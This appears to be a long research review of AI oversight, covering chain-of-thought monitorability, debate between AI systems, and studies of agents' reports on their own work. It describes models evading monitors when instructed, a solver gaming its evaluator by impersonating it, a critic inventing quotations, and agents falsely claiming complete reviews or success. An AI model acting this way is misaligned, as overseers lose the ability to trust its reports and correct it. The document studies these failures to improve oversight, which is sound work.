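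In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) compared written traces with reasoning that models carry out internally, without producing text. They tried to detect when models relied on hints in maths problems and other questions. Success depended less on whether the reasoning was written down than on the type of task and how much access the evaluator had to the model's internal workings. One relevant task feature was whether the correct answer restricted the reasoning that could support it. It should be harder, for instance, to invent working that leads to a particular number than a plausible reason for choosing option B.

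According to *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026), monitoring works when training has preserved the information the evaluator needs in a form it can use. Both parts matter. The diagnosis traces left out the information, while the small evaluator in Howe and Carroll's experiment had all the information it needed but still reached the wrong verdict.

The newest models may reveal less in their reasoning traces. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann et al., October 2025) rated traces on whether a person could follow them and whether they contained all the reasoning needed to reach the output. Several leading models scored highly, but the ratings were not designed to test models that were trying to evade detection. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating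 information in its traces. Astra could also sometimes evade OpenAI's evaluators when researchers instructed it to. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes similar concerns at Anthropic and Google DeepMind about their recent models.

### Evaluator size and thinking time

Davies and Bearman argue that developers should report how well their evaluators detect harmful behaviour from a model's actions alone, from its reasoning trace alone, and from both. OpenAI has published such comparisons since its GPT-5.4 Thinking model. Its reporting on evaluators builds on *Monitoring Monitorability*, a December 2025 paper by Guan and colleagues at the company. Google DeepMind also reports all three conditions, and Anthropic reports results with and without traces on one test. The developers use different tasks and measures, so their results are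 hard to compare directly.

Davies and Bearman also recommend including a test in which the trace contains biased reasoning. This seems important because an evaluator could benefit from traces on average while still approving some violations that it would have caught without them.

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) tests the effect of evaluator size more directly by comparing Qwen2.5 evaluators with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. The evaluators read responses from eight models trained to exploit loopholes in maths problems, and from models that did not exploit them. On a score that reflects both missed cases and false alarms, larger evaluators did better in every setting, but the 72-billion-parameter model was not significantly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

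The stronger cheating models were also harder to catch, which the paper attributes to their better reasoning. This suggests evaluators could catch a smaller share of the cheating over time if developers' main models improve faster than the evaluators do.

There is less direct evidence about thinking time. Anwar and colleagues suggest, based on theory rather than measurement, that larger evaluators and more thinking time can reduce elicitation error. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did much better than the small Llama model in Howe and Carroll's test, but it came from a different developer and also reasoned before giving its verdict, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of other differences between the models.

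Telling the evaluator more clearly what to look for may also help, as it did when Yang and colleagues built a detector around known patterns of misreporting.

### Explanations that cite real evidence but misread it

An evaluator's verdict also depends on what its developer asks it to judge. *Grounded but Misleading* (An, Ng and colleagues, 2026) asked two AI models and 28 people to rate explanations of scam messages. Some explanations cited real warning signs but interpreted them as innocent. For example, one explanation suggested that a threat to lock the reader's bank account might be a routine security procedure.

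| Average rating of these explanations, from 1 to 5 | Helpfulness in explaining the risk | Reference to evidence in the message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.00 | 3.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| People | 3.00 | 3.66 |

The AI evaluators recognised that the explanations were unhelpful and rated them much lower than people did. But they still gave them fairly high scores for referring to evidence, which An and colleagues call a grounding illusion. Those scores may have been correct, since the explanations did refer to details in the message and the evaluators were asked only about that. The danger is that a developer might use this score alone to decide whether an explanation is trustworthy.

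The AI evaluators rated a second set of explanations as more helpful than people did. Another model wrote these explanations under instructions to play down the risk, but without the list of warning signs. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave them average helpfulness ratings of 3.89 and 4.22, compared with 2.68 from people. The AI ratings cover only nine messages per condition, so these differences may not hold more widely. All the evaluators could read the original message, so lack of access to it cannot explain the high ratings.

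### When the evaluator cannot see the outcome

Sometimes the evaluator cannot read the evidence that would settle the question. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026), an AI agent repeatedly edited a website to increase sign-ups, and an evaluator decided whether to keep each edit. A simulation of users determined how many people signed up, and the agent had no access to the simulation itself.

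The agent claimed that all 54 of its edits were improvements, but 56% of them reduced sign-ups or left them unchanged. In one version of the experiment, the agent's claim was enough for an edit to be accepted. In another, a stronger model read the agent's summary, the complete files, the exact changes and its own past verdicts, but not the sign-up numbers. Its instructions were to demand evidence and reject edits by default. A third version kept an edit only if sign-ups rose.

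| Basis for keeping an edit | Improvements accepted | Other edits accepted | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 100% | 100% | 77 |
| Stronger model's verdict | 63% | 40% | 87 |
| Measured sign-ups | 100% | 0% | 113 |

The website started with 33 sign-ups, and the final figures are averages over three runs of six edits each. The zero in the bottom row is true by definition. The stronger model made 18 decisions and, based on the percentages, accepted 5 of the 8 improvements and 4 of the 10 other edits. So 56% of the edits it approved were improvements, compared with 44% of all edits. In one case, it approved a new page design with a list of benefits, which reduced sign-ups by 23.

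Park and Choi then gave the agent a different task with five requirements, such as including an email field, that anyone could check in the website's files. The same evaluator accepted every edit that met more of the requirements and rejected the rest. They conclude that the evaluator had been limited by the information available to it rather than by its capability.

The results support this only in part. In the second task, the evaluator had access to the standard for success, but the task was also much easier because checking for an email field does not require predicting people's behavior. The study also tested only one stronger evaluator, so it cannot show how much better an even stronger one would do. Someone who had run hundreds of website experiments might have made better predictions from the same files.

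In this simulation, however, expertise could help only to a limited extent, because the researchers had chosen how strongly users responded to features such as page size and text length, and the files did not reveal those choices. Real users may also be hard to predict. Park and Choi cite research on online experiments in which, by some reports, about two thirds of the ideas experts found plausible either failed to improve the intended measure or made it worse.

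The measured outcome can also differ from what the website's owner wants. One edit removed a verification step and gained 7 sign-ups. The evaluator rejected it on the grounds that it would only add unverified accounts. The study counts this as an error, but many owners would probably agree with the evaluator.

A more capable evaluator can help when the text contains enough to reach the right verdict, as in Howe and Carroll's experiment, where the larger model was rarely misled by the same kind of traces. But a better reader could not have recovered the effect of a patient's sex from a diagnosis trace that never mentioned it. Researchers detected that influence by running experiments on the models and comparing their answers, rather than relying on the traces.

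## Experiments with opposing arguments

When an evaluator has only one AI system's report, that system chooses what the evaluator reads. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which a second, equally capable AI system argues against the first before the evaluator decides. They expected a lie to be harder to defend than to refute, since a liar has to keep the whole story consistent while a critic needs to find only one mistake. If so, an evaluator may be able to judge an answer they could never have produced.

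*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a code review. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. The coding system traces the function step by step and defends the result. The critic then disputes a single step, which calls a library (code that someone else wrote), and the coding system cites the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The evaluator then only has to look up a version number, which the manager with the billing program could do.

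A critic can greatly reduce how much the evaluator has to check. Suppose a claim rests on 1,000 steps. If the first system divides them into ten groups, the critic picks one, and they repeat this twice more, the evaluator has to check only one step.

A critic also changes which mistakes an evaluator makes. In the earlier example of software with separate reliability and security scores, the evaluator let the system choose which score she checked. With a threshold of 2/3, she accepted 22% of the bad software and rejected 11% of the good. A critic that always argues for rejection will point her to the lower score instead. Her best threshold is then 1/3, and she accepts 11% of the bad software and rejects 22% of the good. Her total error rate is the same, but the critic leaves her better off if accepting bad software does her more harm than rejecting good software.

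### Flaws that neither side can find

All of this assumes that the critic knows where the mistake is. Suppose an agent claims that the repaired billing program never charges a customer twice, and supports this with 200 smaller claims, one for each way a payment can be interrupted. The critic has good reason to believe that one of them is false, because last month's totals don't add up, but it would need weeks of testing to find out which. If it challenges a claim at random, it will pick a true one 199 times out of 200 and lose the debate. The agent may not know where the flaw is either. An honest agent with 200 true claims would also win, so the evaluator learns very little when the critic loses.

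Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it had arisen unintentionally in experiments. An earlier protocol by some of the same researchers as the 2025 paper avoids the problem by requiring the first system to write out its whole argument in a form a person could check. For a large program, that would mean documenting how and why every piece of code works, which would give up most of the saving.

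Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different game, called prover-estimator debate. The first system, the prover, still divides its argument into smaller claims. The second, the estimator, says how likely each claim is to be true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover must then choose a claim and say whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

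In the billing example, the estimator can give each of the 200 claims a probability of 99.5%. If the prover cannot locate the false claim, it cannot reliably point to a probability that is wrong. The 200 probabilities don't establish the conclusion, because one would assign the same ones if one claim were false and nobody knew which. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can use this approach to beat a dishonest prover on average, with an amount of computation comparable to the prover's.

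However, an honest prover with 200 true claims would face the same probabilities. It could show that any one probability was too low, but only by half a percentage point. The proof that honest provers win therefore requires a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion changes little when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. An argument that fails if any of 200 claims fails is very unstable. The agent would do better with overlapping tests that cover each kind of interruption several times, so that a doubt about one test hardly affects the conclusion. If there is no stable argument available, the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true.

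The theorem also relies on humans correctly judging the simple questions at the end of the debate. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects this error.

### Experiments with and without a hidden text

Many early tests of debate used short stories. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by Julian Michael, describes the set-up. The evaluator must answer a question about a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words without reading it, while the debaters have read it and can show verified quotations. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between AI models helped both people and weaker models in this setting, and non-experts reached up to 88% accuracy.

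The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tried debate on maths, coding and logic tasks, where the evaluator could see everything the debaters saw. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate offered little benefit over having the evaluator answer the question directly. Much of the improvement with hidden stories may therefore have come from the quotations, which gave evaluators facts they could not otherwise get. Evaluators of AI systems, by contrast, can often see all of the code but cannot tell whether it works.

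### When a critic helps a weaker model

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an evaluator that can see the whole problem and the proposed answer. They used 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. In each of five pairings, a stronger model solved the problem and argued for its solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the debate condition, the stronger model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. The consultancy condition had no critic, and the model argued for its own answer instead of an assigned one, which makes consultancy harder for debate to beat.

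They scored the evaluators by macro-F1. For right answers, the F1 score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN},$$

where $TP$ is the number of right answers accepted, $FP$ the number of wrong answers accepted and $FN$ the number of right answers rejected. The F1 score for wrong answers works the same way with the roles reversed, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. It penalises an evaluator that says yes to everything. If 70% of answers are right, such an evaluator has an accuracy of 70%, but its two F1 scores are 82% and 0%, so its macro-F1 is only 41%.

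| Stronger model | Evaluator | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Evaluator did its own checking, consultancy | Evaluator did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
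| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt, the gain for Qwen3.5-122B and its evaluator shrank from 14.0 to 7.3 points, because the evaluator did better under consultancy.

In the three pairings where debate helped, the false-positive rate was 7.3 to 10.0 points lower than with consultancy, while evaluators rejected about the same share of right answers. Reducing false positives is more valuable than reducing wrongful rejections if the verdicts serve as training rewards. Hearing only from the consultant made evaluators more inclined to agree with it. In debate, the critic gave them something specific to check, such as an input on which the program would fail.

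Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions for debate to help. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the evaluator is when it sees only the problem and the answer. In the two pairings where debate did not help, the critic was about as good as the evaluator or slightly worse. Second, the evaluator must treat the criticism as a claim to check. The last two columns of the table give the share of correct verdicts in which the evaluator worked something out for itself. Once gpt-oss-20B had a critic's argument to read, it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

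In all five pairings, the stronger model was better at checking answers than at producing them. Debate had no effect in two of those pairings, so this advantage alone wasn't enough to make debate work.

Elasky and colleagues present these conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. Both conditions held in three pairings and both failed in the other two, so the results cannot show which of them is necessary. In a later post, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal add a maths task and restate the condition, saying that debate helps when the evaluator is above some threshold of capability. That threshold cannot simply be skill at the task, because Gemini 3 Flash benefited from debate although it could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of the programming problems and did not benefit.

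The evaluators that benefited ended up within 3 points of the critic's own score, so a developer could have done about as well by adopting the critic's opinion instead. Similarly, Recchia and colleagues' freelancers could have matched their own accuracy by accepting every answer from GPT-4. The evaluator would be worth keeping if the critic had an incentive to mislead. But nobody rewarded these critics for winning, so the experiment doesn't show how well an evaluator would resist a critic that tried to mislead it.

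Rebuttals made almost no difference. In the pairings that benefited, evaluators who saw only the opening statements reached the same verdict as those who also read the rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. On the programming problems, a second consultant helped less than a critic.

### People and AI models reading debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct false beliefs. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The five experiments had 507 participants in total, about half of whom started with the wrong general belief about their topic. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange and chose again. In the debates,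 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended their assigned statement in three turns of up to 100 words.

People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% when they read a debate about the statements. When they spoke to a single consultant instead, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. The percentages imply that 92 people read the debates and 80 spoke to a consultant, so the gain among debate readers was 15 more correct answers.

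Part of this gain might have occurred without people learning anything from the arguments. The debate group began well below 50% accuracy, the rate expected from guessing between two options. If reading the debate had only made them doubt their false beliefs and guess, their accuracy would have risen to about 50%. The main test also compares each group with its own starting point. The debate group finished 9 points above the consultancy group, but a rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −6 to 24 points.

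Debate had mixed effects on AI evaluators. The table shows how they did when the researchers gave them no instructions about what to believe.

| Evaluator | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model from Google, were statistically significant. Gemma answered many of the questions correctly beforehand and did no better than guessing afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell with a consultant, from 84% to 77%.

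In other runs, the researchers instructed models to hold either a true or a false general belief. Debate then raised average accuracy by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 moved slightly further towards the belief it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% with a true belief and fell from 13% to 8% with a false one.

Carro and colleagues also tested groups of evaluators. Combining people's verdicts by vote after a debate raised accuracy from 43% to 63%, but having people discuss the debate did not improve on their separate judgements. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate until they agreed, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Copies in the minority tended to give in, and those with the right answer gave in more often than those with the wrong one. Groups of seven drawn from different models became more accurate after a discussion,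 but these models also had different personas, so the mixture of models may not have caused the improvement.

An earlier experiment found more consistent benefits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19. Half of the participants broadly accepted the scientific consensus and half were sceptical of it. GPT-4o played both the debaters and the consultant, and had access to reference sources in each role. Over 448 sessions of each kind, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. The advantage of debate was clear among people who accepted the consensus, but could have been due to chance among the sceptics.

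People resisted the consultant's one-sided advice poorly. When a person started with the wrong answer and the consultant argued for the right one, the person ended up right 75% of the time. When the person started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, the person abandoned it 51% of the time. People who accepted the consensus switched from right to wrong in 23% of consultancy sessions and 9% of debates.

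Weaker AI evaluators in this experiment also did better with debate than with a consultant. With debate, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, reached 71% accuracy, about the same as people and 19 points higher than with a consultant. This is evidence that an opposing argument protects a weak evaluator against one-sided persuasion, but it doesn't show that the model was more accurate than it would have been without reading any arguments.

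### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of baseline. Carro and colleagues tested a version of the same small Qwen model and found that it was less accurate after a debate than before it, though not significantly. Rahman and colleagues compared debate with a consultant that argued for the wrong answer half of the time. Qwen2.5-7B did little better with the consultant than a model that always agreed with the consultant would. Both results can be true of the same model if debate harms its judgement somewhat, but much less than a one-sided argument does.

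Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the evaluator lacks. The statements in their experiment were about established facts that were probably in the models' training data, which would explain why most of the AI evaluators were at least 85% accurate before they read any arguments. Debate could do little to improve their accuracy, but a persuasive case for the false statement could still mislead them. The human evaluators knew much less. In the experiment with hidden stories, even a strong model could not have learned the answers in advance.

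The size of the gap between debater and evaluator may also matter, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments, debate could reduce accuracy when the evaluator was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Carro and colleagues tentatively place their own results in this pattern, suggesting that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in capability and the small open models too far below them. But people presumably had the largest gap, and they benefited. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 also started with the same accuracy and moved in opposite directions, so a general measure of capability doesn't explain the results very well. Elasky and colleagues compared how well the critic and the evaluator could judge the particular answers being evaluated. This comparison is more promising because a developer can make it before relying on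 debate.

Oversight does seem to fail more often when the system is much more capable than its evaluator. According to Elasky and colleagues, a 2025 study by Joshua Engels and others compared four oversight games and found that debate succeeded most often at a given gap in ability, but that all four succeeded less often as the system under evaluation grew stronger.

The experiments also differ in whether the debaters could choose their side. Suppose a critic that is free to agree objects to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. If an answer was 70% likely to be right, the objection alone lowers that to about 37%, whatever reasons the critic gives. An objection from a critic that must always object gives no evidence until the evaluator assesses its reasons. Carro and colleagues assigned the sides, so their evaluators could judge only by the arguments. Elasky and colleagues let the critic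 agree, which may be why the opening statement provided nearly all of the benefit and why the evaluators came so close to the critic's accuracy.

In the exam experiment described earlier, one model wrote arguments for and against an answer. Every answer came with objections, so the experiment is closer to assigned debate in this respect.

### Training models to debate

Developers could use debate to decide what to reward during training, but a critic trained to win might become less helpful than one that gives an honest opinion. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success in making evaluators more accurate by training models to debate. Each debater defended an assigned answer to a question about a story.

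Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class to solve difficult maths problems and criticise solutions at the same time. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, served as the evaluator and did not change during training. It judged each solution eight times. If it accepted the solution six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. In a baseline without a critic, the evaluator read only the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

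Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its solutions eventually became less accurate. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the evaluator or a critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the evaluator's assessments became more superficial and shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), a much smaller study, found that training against an evaluator's mistakes had a similar effect. Evaluators that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones were fooled less, but the study could not separate the effect of their skill from that of the size of the gap.

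With debate, the relationship between the evaluator's verdicts and the truth stayed about as strong through most of training. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The comparable figures were 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider this stability more important than the 2-point improvement over training without a critic. A developer who has no answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, and so doesn't know when to stop training.

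The debates needed word limits to work. In preliminary runs without them, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the evaluator favoured verbose arguments. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also stop a critic from explaining a subtle mistake properly. Kenton and colleagues think a critic trained without such limits would probably learn to exploit the evaluator by default.

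One version of the critic's instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that affected the answer. The critic conceded often early in training but rarely by the end, because it was rewarded more when the evaluator rejected a solution. When a critic nearly always objects, the fact that it objected is little evidence of an error, so the evaluator has to assess the objection itself, a step that gpt-oss-20B largely skipped in Elasky and colleagues' experiment.

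The researchers then weakened the evaluator by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic began inventing quotations from the solution and falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the evaluator often believed it. Letting the solver reply to the critic made the evaluator more reliable and brought the solver's accuracy close to what it had been with the stronger evaluator. Rebuttals had made no difference in Elasky and colleagues' study, perhaps because critics not trained to win rarely invented objections that needed an answer.

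Even a critic with an incentive to be right may struggle to convince a weak evaluator. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the evaluator to the correct verdict. The critic improved only slowly, although the same model learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when rewarded for that directly. They suggest that the evaluator's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the evaluator was too resistant to changing them.

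A similar experiment in 2026 by Lennie Wells and colleagues had a worse outcome. According to Kenton and colleagues, training on debates made the solver more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and exploitation of the evaluator increased. They point out that the model had nearly mastered its maths problems before training, which they think led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning artificially. Kenton and colleagues had avoided this by choosing harder problems. But their evaluator could solve about two thirds of those problems itself, so neither experiment tests debate with an evaluator as far behind the system as the manager is behind her coding agent.

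## Records of what agents say about their own work

The manager cannot read her coding agent's log, but researchers can read such logs, and several 2026 studies use them to check agents' final messages. The studies compare the claims in each message with the log, test results, or the final state of the files or computer.

### What counts as a false claim

A log shows whether the agent did what it says it did, and the end state shows whether the work succeeded. An agent may truthfully report every step and still be wrong that the steps solved the problem.

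Smyth and colleagues and *AgentSWE* count only claims that the record of the work contradicts. In *AgentSWE*, for example, a report that the agent's tests passed does not become false if the product later fails a hidden test. Yang and colleagues also count claims that the record does not support.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) counts a misreport only if the developer objected to it in the conversation.

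Two other studies compare an agent's claim of success with an automatic check of the end state, whose result the agent never sees. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. *CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that write programs to control a simulated two-armed robot.

| Setting | What counts as false | How often |
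|---|---|---|
| File reviews, 12 models | Claiming a complete review with a file unopened | 36% of reviews, 53% of incomplete reviews |
| Sampled coding reports | At least one claim the log contradicts or does not support | 37% of reports |
| Developers' objections | Misreporting the status of the work | 23% of the problems developers raised |
| Desktop tasks, stronger agent | Claiming success after a failure | 18% of runs, 90% of failures |
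| Robot tasks, 9 systems | Claiming success after a failure | 11% of attempts, 15% of failures |

Ranking these settings by their rates would be a mistake, because even within one row the rate depends on the denominator. The stronger desktop agent made 64 false claims of success, which is 18% of its 361 runs, 19% of its success claims and 90% of its failures. An evaluator who has just read a success claim needs the 19%, while someone asking whether the agent admits failure needs the 90%.

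### Reviews of files the agent never opened

Smyth and colleagues gave twelve models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or vetting a collection of mathematical proofs. All the files for a job fit in each model's context window, so agents did not skip files for lack of room. The prompts were neutral and asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, which left 1,140 runs.

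The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file. Lines read by subagents, helper agents that a main agent can delegate work to, also counted. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each final report with the list of unopened files. Agents opened every file in only 32% of runs. The last three columns of the table describe what they reported in the other runs.

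| Model | Opened every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 18% | 9% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
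| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 4% | 40% | 56% |

Which model looks best depends on how a misleading report is defined. Grok 4.6 had the lowest rate of false claims, but it usually avoided them by saying nothing about the files it had skipped. Claude Opus 5 made false claims six times as often, but it also admitted skipping files more often than any other model. Smyth and colleagues call both silence and false claims misleading, and the two together account for 80% of incomplete reviews. Including silence seems fair here, since someone who asks for a review of every file will probably take silence to mean that the agent reviewed them all.

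Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in another 409. A claim of complete review was therefore right at most 47% of the time, even if agents made that claim in all 366 complete reviews. This figure overstates how reliable the claims were, because a file counted as opened if the agent read just one line of it. Agents read every line in only 19% of runs.

The researchers had planted defects in the files to see whether the gaps mattered. Agents missed 32% of the defects when they had opened every file, 58% when they falsely claimed they had, and 77% when they admitted they had not. Part of the difference arose because admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were especially hard to spot. But readers of those reports at least knew the review was incomplete.

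In another 1,200 runs with six Claude and GPT models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Delegation helped agents cover more files. But in reviews that were still incomplete, the Claude models misled the reader more often with subagents than without, and the GPT models did so nearly every time either way.

The rates come from only five jobs, which the researchers made demanding because agents did not reliably overclaim on simpler ones. An evaluator should therefore not expect half of all incomplete work to come with a false claim of completeness. The researchers also refined the jobs by testing them mainly on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

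### Reports to working developers

Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents, and used GPT-5.4 to find episodes where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its actions. They found 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers judged 93% of a sample of 200 to be genuine. Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes. Only two problems were more common: breaking a developer's explicit instructions and misunderstanding what the developer wanted.

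The 22.58% is a share of episodes, not of sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, which would affect at most 18% of sessions even if each occurred in a different one. The true rate of false reports could still be higher, because the count misses cases where a developer believed a false report or fixed the problem without mentioning it.

Inaccurate self-reporting also made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026, but this does not establish that agents became less honest. Developers raised fewer problems per message over that period, so the share could rise without any increase in false reports. Inaccurate self-reporting also made up 27% of episodes with agents that run in a command line and 20% with agents built into a code editor, and the data contain more command-line sessions in later months. Within each group, the upward trend was not statistically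 significant.

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 of these annotations and kept the cases where the agent admitted the fault when challenged. They could classify 339 false or unsupported claims.

| Kind of claim | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations, such as counts or check results | 45 | 13.3% |
| Unsupported or incorrect technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% |
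| Work or evidence attributed to the wrong thing | 28 | 8.3% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some claims fit more than one description. They cover only claims that a developer noticed and an agent conceded. A developer can easily notice that a supposedly finished feature does not work, but may never discover that an explanation of an old bug was wrong. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than of those counted here.

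The "Done." message from the agent that uploaded its work to the wrong branch is one of the 235. The agent had to update a pull request, which is a proposal to change a shared project. The pull request followed a branch in a contributor's separate copy of the project, but the agent had created a new branch in the main project. After reading "Done.", the developer saw that the pull request still had conflicts and questioned the report. The agent looked up the branch's name and tried uploading under it, but it was still using the main project, so nothing changed. Eventually it worked out where the pull request came from, connected to the contributor's copy and uploaded the work there. It then checked the pull request and found no conflicts.

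The agent had passed 225 tests before uploading, so its test results would have satisfied an evaluator who asked for them. Checking the pull request would have exposed the problem. In Yang and colleagues' cases, resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further messages from the developer and 12.7 minutes of recorded work by the agent, although half the cases took less than 5.6 minutes.

Tang and colleagues checked a separate sample of 435 reports against the corresponding logs to estimate how often false claims occur when nobody has complained. At least one claim was unfaithful in 162 reports, or 37%, and three or more were in 57. They note that Claude models wrote about 95% of the annotated responses in this source of conversations, so the figure is weak evidence about other developers' agents.

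An agent can also test its work properly and then change it. In four of the six contradicted reports on newly built agents in *AgentSWE*, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its finished program produced the required output in both practice cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

### Whether stronger agents report better

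Kumar and colleagues ran a strong and a weak agent on the same 361 desktop tasks. The strong one used Alibaba's qwen3.7-plus model, and the weak one was UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 (80%) | 113 (31%) |
| Success claims | 331 | 214 |
| Success claims that were right | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Solved tasks with a success claim | 92% | 85% |
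| Failed tasks with a success claim | 90% | 48% |
| Declared failures | 0 | 142 |

The stronger agent's claims of success were correct more often than the weaker agent's, but they were almost useless for telling which tasks it had solved. It claimed success on 92% of the tasks it solved and 90% of those it failed, a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, so a claim barely raised the chance of success above the agent's overall rate of 80.3%. The weaker agent's ratio was about 1.79, so a claim raised its chance of success from 31% to 45%.

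The stronger agent's success claims were right more often only because it failed less often. If it had still solved the same tasks but reported its results the way the weaker agent did, about 88% of its success claims would have been right. If the weaker agent had reported the way the stronger one did, only 32% of its success claims would have been right.

The difference in honesty between the two systems is less clear than it appears in the bottom row. An earlier stage of the stronger system correctly refused 20 tasks as impossible, so it did tell users about some tasks it could not do. These refusals are probably among the solved tasks without a success claim. If so, excluding them raises the likelihood ratio to about 1.10. The weaker agent made no success claim in 147 runs and reached the 100-step limit in 147 runs. If these are the same runs, many of its 142 declared failures may only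 record that it ran out of steps. That would still help a reader, but it would not show that the agent recognised its own failures.

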